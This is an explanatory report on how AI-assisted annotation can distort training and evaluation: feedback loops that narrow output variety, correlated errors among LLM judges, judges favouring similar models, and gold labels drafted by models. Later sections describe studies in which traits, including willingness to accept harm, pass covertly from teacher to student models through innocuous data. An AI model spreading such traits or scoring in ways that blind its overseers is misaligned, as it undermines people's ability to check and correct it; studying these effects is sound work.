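Suppose a model writes half its answers in a plain style and half in a polished style, and polished answers earn 1 point more reward. People who see one of each pick the polished answer 73% of the time. If each round trains the model on the answers people pick from pairs, the share of polished answers rises from 50% to 62% after one round, 72% after two and 82% after three. After ten rounds it is 99.7%, although people would still pick the plain answer 27% of the time if the model offered one of each.

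Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens generally. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^r\*,

where Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r across the model's outputs and r\* is the highest reward the first model could reach. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs are better liked than others. Since it can't exceed e^r\*, the variance must shrink to zero. If the first model had some chance of producing outputs with the highest reward, the series converges on those outputs alone, in the proportions in which the first model produced them. Variety survives only among outputs that people like equally well.

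The result is closely related to RLHF, which usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When people choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of retraining on their choices are equivalent to RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. Each further round therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty, which lets the model move further from the original.

Adding real data in every round limits the drift. Suppose the real data are half plain and half polished. The polished share settles at 56% if picks make up a third of the training data, 61% if they make up half, and 89% if they make up nine-tenths.

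Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model's distribution can move from that of the real data. The KL divergence, which measures this difference, never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)), where λ is the ratio of picks to real data and K is the number of options people choose from. The limit holds only if picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter when people choose from four images. It can preserve human variety only if the real data still comes from humans. In July 2026, 10% of the 10,000 English-language web pages sampled by the Pew Research Center (2026) showed significant signs of AI authorship.

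Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on a model that generated points in eight clusters, with higher rewards for points near the centre of one cluster. When the model trained only on selected points, it eventually generated only that cluster. When half the training data were real, the model remained stable and produced more points in the preferred region.

### When the picks follow a model's score

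These theorems assume a fixed reward that reflects what people like. But if an assistant scores the outputs, annotators' choices partly follow its scores, and the loop selects for whatever the assistant scores highly.

No people took part in the experiments by Ferbach and colleagues. In the image tests, a classifier supplied the reward, so these tests show the extreme case in which picks depend entirely on a model's score. The researchers started with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 picks. When the reward was the classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to producing airplanes.

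In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the balance between the ten classes became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An assistant that gives higher scores to answers that are easy for it to judge could narrow a language model's output in the same way.

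When the researchers mixed two parts real data with one part picks, the classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Judging by the numbers of images, each pick was probably chosen from 20. In that case, the theoretical limit would apply only when picks made up less than 5% of the data, so the generator was more stable than the theory guarantees.

Even a slight preference in the assistant can matter if it is consistent, because it pushes all annotators in the same direction, while their individual tastes may cancel out. Suppose annotators have no overall preference between plain and polished answers, but the assistant's scores lead them to pick the polished one in 52% of pairs that contain one of each. If each model trains only on the picked answers, the polished share rises from 50% to 60% after ten rounds and 98% after a hundred.

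The assistant's scores may also change when the developer retrains it. Suppose the assistant prefers text like its own, as some models do when they act as judges, so it scores a style higher the more often the current model uses it. A reward of k × ln p can represent this preference, where p is the style's current share and k is the strength of the effect. If annotators are otherwise indifferent and choose from many answers, each round raises the ratio between the two styles' shares to the power 1 + k.

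With k = 0.5, a polished share of 60% grows to 65%, 71%, 80%, 89% and 96% over five rounds. If 60% of the first model's answers had been plain, the plain share would have grown at the same rate. The outcome depends on which style the first model used more often, not on the annotators' taste.

### Text that a chatbot drafts or polishes

Besides choosing between answers, annotators write critiques, explanations of their choices, and example answers for a language model to imitate. If a chatbot drafts this text, its style enters the training data directly. The wording is also partly the chatbot's when it only polishes what an annotator wrote, though the opinion may still be the annotator's. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that even light editing by a language model can change a text's meaning and voice.

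Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often online workers use chatbots without saying so. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize abstracts of medical papers. Using a classifier trained to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the 46 new summaries. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But the sample was small, and chatbots are particularly well suited to summarizing.

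A larger study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform used mainly by researchers, had used a language model for the same task. In a follow-up with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% without restrictions and 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy.

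The summaries flagged as machine-written contained 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. They also scored 46% for similarity to one another, compared with 27% for the others. Someone checking the summaries one at a time would probably have preferred the flagged ones, and would have noticed the loss of variety only by comparing summaries. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because a classifier that detects ChatGPT's style selects texts that resemble each other.

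More recent estimates for Prolific are lower. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones in July and August 2025. They identified suspected chatbot users from copying and pasting and from participants' own admissions. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. They flagged none of the Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI.

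*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate from keystroke data on 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted answers that they appeared not to have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These figures don't prove that chatbot use has declined since 2023, because the detection methods differ and answering a few survey questions is less work than summarizing a medical abstract.

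Surveys of workers and researchers suggest that the practice is more widespread than the rate in any one task would indicate. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a study by Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero in which about a third of some 800 Prolific users said they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions, most often for help expressing their thoughts.

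Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from online workers. Of these, 44 reported seeing machine-written answers, though researchers who had encountered the problem may have been more likely to take part. Fourteen of the 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were unusually similar, and six had kept suspect answers in their data without treating them differently. Fully automated respondents are a separate issue, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of such AI agents on most platforms.

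In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users typically mentioned four themes when asked how drone operators should handle their data, while other participants mentioned one. The suspected users' answers were also closer to each other in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for other participants, on a scale where 1 means the same. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one other participant did.

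A single chatbot answer can therefore cover more ground than one person's answer, even though a collection of chatbot answers covers less than a collection of people's. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, and nearly all the participants they were compared with came from Prolific, so some of these differences may be due to the platforms.

There is less evidence about text written to train AI models. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an Inc. magazine report on internal documents from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to the documents, contributors to a Google project in 2023 and 2024 submitted "GPT-generated thought processes" along with other spam. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before delivering data to customers. Mercor, which supplies reviewers for work on ChatGPT, contractually forbids the use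 of language models, according to International Business Times Australia.

A well-written explanation doesn't show that the annotator chose carefully. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots could answer the check, and Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the rest. An annotator who does this could submit a careless choice between A and B with a persuasive justification. A model trained on both would learn from a noisy label and pick up the chatbot's style from the justification.

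### Noise or real disagreement

Losing variety in labels matters less if much of that variety is error. International Business Times Australia reports that one contractor who had trained models for several companies told 404 Media about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. If such behaviour explains most of the disagreement between annotators, an assistant that makes their labels more alike may be removing noise.

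Agreement rates between annotators don't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference. Suppose 30% of labels for a certain kind of item favour answer A, and any two annotators agree 58% of the time. This could happen because everyone prefers B but records A by mistake 30% of the time, or because 30% of people consistently prefer A and nobody makes mistakes. An assistant that always recommends B improves the labels in the first case, but suppresses the views of 30% of people in the second.

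Asking the same people to label the same items again can distinguish noise from real disagreement. If the disagreement is all noise, people agree with their own earlier labels only 58% of the time, no more often than they agree with anyone else. If it is all real, they agree with themselves every time. If they agree with themselves 82% of the time, the figures fit a population in which 25% prefer A and everyone makes mistakes 10% of the time. The second labelling should come after people have forgotten their first answers, and both must be unassisted, because someone who asks the same chatbot twice may appear to have a firm opinion.

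Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a test close to this one. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset, both by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better one. Two students judged each pair. A student expressed the same preference in both formats 60% of the time. Different students agreed with each other 54% of the time when rating and 59% when choosing. The students agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement did not come from stable personal preferences.

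However, the change of format may have lowered self-agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that the two tasks may measure somewhat different things, and few of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Repeating the same task would separate inconsistency from the effect of the format. Language models also tended to agree with each other more than people did, which Dsouza and Kovatchev consider a possible sign of bias and lack of diversity in the models.

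Stable differences between groups can also reveal real disagreement. Suppose 50% of teachers and 10% of engineers prefer answer A. If new samples of teachers and engineers show the same difference on similar items, random mistakes can't explain it. This works even when individual annotators are inconsistent, because their mistakes average out within each group. To run the test, developers need to keep individual labels and relevant information about the annotators, since a majority label combines everyone's answers into one.

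Undisclosed chatbot use can hide such group differences. In the study Zulkey describes, men, Black participants, Republicans and college graduates were among those more likely to say they used AI writing tools. If chatbots make answers more alike, these groups' views could be harder to detect in the data than those of people who write for themselves.

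## Errors shared by the assisting model and the trained model

A developer could use another company's model as the assistant to keep a model from learning from its own judgments. But the other model may well make the same mistakes, and the labels can then correct them only if the annotator overrules the assistant.

### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose the assistant and the trained model are each wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items (0.1 × 0.1). To measure dependence, researchers write down a 1 for every item a model gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, and calculate the correlation r between the two models' lists. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses this measure. For two models with the same error rate p, it follows that

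P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, both models are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of items. Each model is wrong on 10% of items, so it shares more than half of its errors with the other.

In general, the assistant shares a fraction p + r(1 − p) of the trained model's errors. The labels correct the remaining errors and any shared errors that annotators catch. The table assumes that both models are wrong on 10% of items, and that annotators catch 30% of wrong suggestions and never change a correct one.

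| Correlation between the models' errors | Trained model's errors that the assistant shares | Trained model's errors that the labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 61.5% |
| 1 (same model) | 100% | 30% |

Leading models tend to make errors on the same prompts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers for 400 prompts from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for this task. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a larger group of six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Switching to another company's model would therefore have done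 little to make the errors more independent.

The table's middle row may be too optimistic because the table applies the same catch rate to all wrong suggestions. An error that two models make may be unusually plausible, so annotators may miss it more often.

### What agreement between several models is worth

A developer could also show annotators the verdicts of several models. If their errors are correlated, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each of n models has errors with variance v, and every pair of models has error correlation r. The variance of their average error is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). For m independent models it would be v/m. The two are equal when

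m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

so m is the effective number of independent models. At r = 0.77, three models count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation can never raise the number above 1/r, which is 1.3.

The figure of 0.77 comes from Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The average barely changed, to 0.78, when he left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. (Spiro puts the effective number of models at 1.3, slightly more than the formula gives.)

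However, this correlation overstates how much the models' judgments have in common, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. If two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for questions that turn out "yes" half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the researchers behind those figures calculated errors in the same way.

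Right-or-wrong judgments are less prone to this problem, although mistakes in the reference labels can still make models appear to err together. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the reference labels for ten smaller judges, the average correlation between the judges' errors rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they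 all agreed. An annotator who saw nine matching verdicts would therefore have good reason to trust them, but much less than if the models' errors were independent.

Some questions are harder than others, which makes even otherwise unrelated models err together. Kohli sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty explained only 7–14% of the shortfall in accuracy on this dataset. Still, labels that miss an error because the item is hard for both models are no better than labels that miss it for another reason.

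Adding weaker models as judges can make a panel more independent. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a separate safety dataset, the leading models had less of an advantage and the mixed panel did best. Choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee independence either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that such a jury still made dependent errors when all its members received the same prompt.

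### Which models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

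similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models match on 91% of items, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For questions with two possible answers and models of equal accuracy, this similarity equals the error correlation r. The full measure, CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. Two models that give an option 49% and 51% therefore count as similar, even though their top answers differ.

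Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with results for 71 models on questions with three wrong options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

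Kim and colleagues also estimated that agreement was about 2 percentage points higher on Helm and 7 points higher on Hugging Face when two models had the same developer, and 8 points higher on Hugging Face when they shared a base architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

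Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are closer to the truth or more tempting, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, offers some support. On its Arabic questions, 34% of models' errors were options that nearly matched the right one, and 27% were options from unrelated groups. People can choose the same wrong options as models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) used models' answers to predict which wrong option would attract the most people in reading tests. The prediction was right for 54% of questions, against 35% by chance. If an answer tempts both models and people, annotators may choose it even without seeing a suggestion.

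Similarity also affects the scores an assistant gives. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without access to the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. (Preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its own output, is a narrower problem.)

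Kim and colleagues found that on multiple-choice tests, a judge that relies on its own answers marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong whenever it would have answered incorrectly. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones. If an assistant shows annotators such scores, a newer model's better answer may get a lower score because the assistant can't recognize that it is better.

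### Errors that people share, and errors they don't

Models could pass their shared errors on to people, or they could have learned them from people. Spiro looked for evidence of both. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, he compared the site's combined human forecast just before the launch with the forecast three months later. The human forecasts had moved slightly towards what the models would later predict (a correlation of 0.20). But they had also moved towards the actual outcomes, and once Spiro controlled for this, the models had no statistically significant influence.

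This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a reasonable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters who were much more accurate than the models. Unlike the participants who picked up a classifier's bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, they did not all see a model's answer, and some may never have asked for one.

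Spiro then compared the average bias of people and models in five subject areas. On questions about technology, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points before ChatGPT's launch. Across the five areas, the correlation between the human and model biases was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant. Spiro concludes that the models probably inherited human biases from their training data. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only five areas and both sets of errors were calculated from the same outcomes. If he is right, some of the assistant's errors would also appear in unassisted labels, and hiding its suggestions would not remove them.

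Models share other errors with each other but not with the people whose labels serve as the standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, at judging written work against a list of criteria. The decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so their errors might be expected to differ from those of ordinary language models.

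For each decision model, Jev and the Decider, Rao and Callison-Burch picked the 84 graded judgments on which it was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven datasets. They then checked the verdicts of three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on the same items, which gave 252 verdicts per decision model. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, the expected rates would have been 50.3% for Jev and 47.9% for the Decider. The researchers estimated these baselines from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

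In a set of essays by language learners, the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than expected. They were still not useful as a check, because all 36 of their verdicts in those cases were also wrong, and 20 were even further below the human grade than the Decider's.

Shared errors also limited the gain from combining the two kinds of judge. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model handles the items it is confident about and passes the rest to one of the three language models. Its accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than the best single judge's, even when they chose the confidence cutoff with hindsight. A labelling project that sent annotators only the items its assistant was unsure about would have a similar weakness, because the assistant's confident errors would enter the data unchecked.

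Some of these "errors" may not be mistakes. On datasets with several human raters per item, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, or the models may have read the criteria too literally. Some errors may also have passed from one model to another through training labels, since the Decider's training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative of one of the language models in the comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell these explanations apart.

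### How labels pass mistakes on

The trained model can learn the assistant's mistakes even if it doesn't share them at first. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from smaller ones, with no person in between. In many cases, the large models agreed with the small models' labels more often than those labels were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. In one experiment, large models learned to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred. When they were much larger than the models that supplied the labels, their accuracy rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

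The students did not copy all of their supervisor's errors, and larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, although training pushed all of them to imitate it. Burns and colleagues reduced imitation further by changing the training to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this typically raised the share of the accuracy gap that the student closed from about 25% to nearly 80% on language tasks. The gap is the difference between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. But this method can help only when the student's own prediction is right, because extra confidence reinforces any error the student already shares with its supervisor.

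Goel and colleagues repeated this kind of training with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 tasks. Students gained more when their initial judgments differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%.

Some of this gain came from knowledge the student lacked. Goel and colleagues looked at test items that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42% of these items right. An assistant can therefore improve the trained model more when their gaps in knowledge differ. Goel and colleagues point out that these are correlations. A causal test would require making a model less similar to another without making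 it less capable.

Labels and other training data can also pass on traits unrelated to their content. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes the original demonstration by Cloud and colleagues, who called the effect subliminal learning. A teacher model that preferred owls produced sequences of whole numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquired the preference.

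The effect depends partly on the student and teacher starting from the same model. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) shows this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A student learned to read digits by imitating its teacher's responses to pure noise, but only if both networks had started with the same random weights. When they start with the same weights, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student's internal representations towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also reports much weaker transfer between different language models.

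More recent experiments show that a student model doesn't always need to share a starting point with its teacher to pick up the teacher's traits. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of the same model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and only correct answers went into the training data. Students trained on these answers picked up the difference even when they were built on other base models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided the harmful option in 59% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers from a second model family.

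The difference was hard to see in the answers. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions, often for ordinary words such as "how" or "rather" that a person checking for accuracy would have had no reason to change. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap between students shrank by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for another student.

Tang and Yen also found transfer when students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 36% of scenarios when trained on the cautious teacher's scores and 28% when trained on the other teacher's. These scores compared the teacher's and student's word probabilities throughout each answer, so they contained far more information than a choice between A and B. None of these experiments passed the data through an annotator who chose between answers. The risk of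 unrelated traits spreading is therefore clearest where the assistant drafts text for training, and unproven where it only influences preference labels.

### One blind spot in the loop

Suppose the assistant in the file-path example comes from a different company than the trained model but also misses the security flaw in answer A. It praises A's clarity, so the annotator focuses on readability, where A is better, rather than on how A handles directory names, and chooses A.

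If the trained model already prefers A, a label that wrongly favors A reinforces that preference. If it prefers B, the label pushes it towards A, although one label may not be enough to change its judgment. Many labels with the same flaw are more likely to change it, because they form a consistent pattern that is easy to learn.

If annotators used the same assistant to prepare the test set, the test won't reveal the error either, and the error can persist from round to round.

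The developer might ask a third company's model to judge the result. Suppose each model is wrong on 8% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, roughly as for GPT, Claude and Grok on RewardBench. The new judge would then also be wrong on about 60% of the items the assistant gets wrong (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). If their errors were independent, it would be wrong on 8% of those items.

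## Test answers and gold labels produced with model help

A quick way to make a test set is to have a model draft the answers and people correct them. Any mistakes people miss become gold labels, so the test counts them as right answers.

Suppose a developer has the assistant draft answers to 1,000 yes-or-no test questions, and it gets 200 wrong. Reviewers correct 80 of these errors, miss the other 120 (60%), and leave all the right answers unchanged. The developer then uses the test to compare the assistant with a rival model that is also 80% accurate but whose errors are independent of the assistant's.

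| | Assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match a right gold label | 800 | 704 |
| Answers that match a wrong gold label | 120 | 24 |
| Score | 92% | 72.8% |

The assistant matches all 120 wrong gold labels because it wrote them. The rival answers 96 of those 120 questions correctly and is marked wrong each time. A perfect model would score only 88%, less than the assistant.

Improving the assistant can also lower its score. If a new version gets 50 of the 120 questions right and nothing else changes, its accuracy rises from 80% to 85% but its score falls from 92% to 87%. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Soboroff's warning that a language model used to write the reference answers becomes a ceiling on performance.

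A real rival's errors would probably be correlated with the assistant's. If reviewers miss shared and unshared errors at the same rate, the rival's score in this example is 72.8% plus 19.2 points times that correlation. At a correlation of 0.56, the average for GPT, Claude and Grok on RewardBench, the rival would score 83.6%. The test would then overrate both models, but the assistant would still lead by 8 points.

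Schroeder and colleagues found that average F1 rose from .47 to .79 for GPT-4, the assisting model. To find out how much of such a gain other models share, researchers need gold labels made from at least two models' drafts.

### Two parsers and three sets of gold labels

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran this experiment in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, using 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each word, annotators recorded its part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" is a noun that depends on "need" as its object.

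The researchers produced three sets of gold labels for the same sentences. For one set, an annotator analysed each sentence from scratch and a second annotator reviewed the result. For the other two, an annotator corrected a parser's output, from the Turbo parser for one set and the RBG parser for the other, each paired with a part-of-speech tagger. The researchers randomly assigned people to these roles for each sentence and didn't tell reviewers whether a person or a program had produced the analysis.

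The table gives the share of words for which each parser found both the right link and the right relation.

| Gold labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were practically tied when scored against labels written from scratch. Each parser led when annotators had made the labels by correcting its output, Turbo by 4.3 points and RBG by 3.5.

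On average, a parser gained 6.3 points when the gold labels were corrected from its own output, and 2.5 points when they were corrected from the other parser's. The parsers shared some choices that differed from those of people working from scratch, so labels based on one parser's draft also raised the other's score. Overall, a parser had 36% fewer errors in links and relations, and 49% fewer in parts of speech, when scored against labels corrected from its own output than against labels written from scratch.

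Many annotation projects would probably see a larger effect. The five annotators were MIT students who had studied linguistics, trained for two months, and already annotated about 800 sentences each. They also had to delete a mark beside each word to accept the draft's analysis of it, which discouraged passive approval.

Berzak and colleagues also tested whether starting from a parser's draft made the gold labels worse. Where labels edited from a draft differed from labels written from scratch, an annotator who had not worked on the sentence ranked them without knowing their origin. These annotators preferred the labels written from scratch in 57–64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The preference was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons.

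Most of the damage came from mistakes specific to one parser. Judges preferred the label written from scratch 74–85% of the time when a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser proposed, but only 52–58% of the time when both parsers had proposed it. Some of the 2.5-point gain may therefore not be inflation, because a parser scored against labels written from scratch can be marked wrong for a defensible analysis.

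Berzak and colleagues suggest that annotators review the parts where several parsers agree and analyse the rest from scratch. This would save time and avoid most of the quality loss, but it would keep any mistakes the parsers share.

Extra review may explain part of the quality difference, since two people worked on each sentence in the set labeled from scratch, but only one person corrected each parser's output. A 1993 experiment for the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of annotated English sentences, found instead that corrected machine output was better than labels written from scratch, but nobody had reviewed the labels written from scratch.

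The 1993 experiment also found that annotators agreed on 96.5% of part-of-speech tags when they corrected a program's output and on 92.8% when they worked from scratch. As with GPT-4's suggested themes, annotators could have agreed more because they started from the same draft.

### When the reference diagnosis includes the test

Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, define it as the bias that arises when classifying patients as sick or healthy depends partly on the result of the test under study. They include cases where the experts making the diagnosis know the test result, much as a reviewer of a draft knows the assistant's answer. The bias typically raises both measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and measured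 specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for heart failure. The two cardiologists who made the reference diagnosis did not see the blood test results, but they saw the patients' chest X-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues note that this shows only that the cardiologists gave the X-rays a lot of weight.

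*Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (Karch, Koch and colleagues, 2016) estimated the size of the bias for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that only an autopsy can confirm with certainty. Doctors diagnose living patients from a combination of symptoms and tests, including one for the protein 14-3-3. Studies that check the 14-3-3 test against this combined diagnosis therefore partly check it against itself.

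The researchers simulated 5,000 patients in the scenario they considered most realistic, and 4,500 of them did not have the disease. The 14-3-3 test had a true specificity of 70%, so it wrongly flagged 1,350 of those 4,500. The combined diagnosis was also wrong about 400 of the 1,350, so a study would count those 400 false alarms as correct detections. The estimated specificity was about 5 percentage points too high. In other scenarios the error reached 20 points.

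With an overestimate of 5 points, the study would have missed 30% of the test's false alarms. Some of the patients who got those false alarms could have had a different, treatable disease.

Using only confirmed diagnoses can make matters worse. Karch and colleagues assumed that 60% of patients had an autopsy if the 14-3-3 test and the combined diagnosis disagreed, 40% if both were positive and 20% if both were negative. A study limited to autopsied patients would then include 730 of the test's false positives but only 650 of its 3,150 true negatives, and would estimate a specificity of 47% instead of the true 70%. A developer would make the same mistake by collecting unassisted labels only for items on which reviewers had disagreed with the assistant. Collecting them for a random sample of items avoids this.

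Incorporation bias doesn't always have a noticeable effect. *Bias in the physical examination of patients with lumbar radiculopathy* cites a systematic review that found no significant effect across the studies it covered. The size of the effect depends on how much the test contributes to the reference diagnosis and how often that diagnosis is wrong.

### Translations made by editing a draft

In the parser experiment, the gold labels favoured a parser partly because annotators missed its mistakes. Gold translations can favour a translation system even if annotators catch every mistake, because a sentence usually has many good translations.

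Developers often score a translation system by comparing its output with a reference translation. Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, is a cheap way to produce the reference. Suppose system A translates a sentence as "The committee moved the meeting to Monday because of the storm", but the correct day is Tuesday. The translator changes only that word, and the result becomes the reference. System B correctly translates the same sentence as "Owing to the storm, the panel postponed its session until Tuesday".

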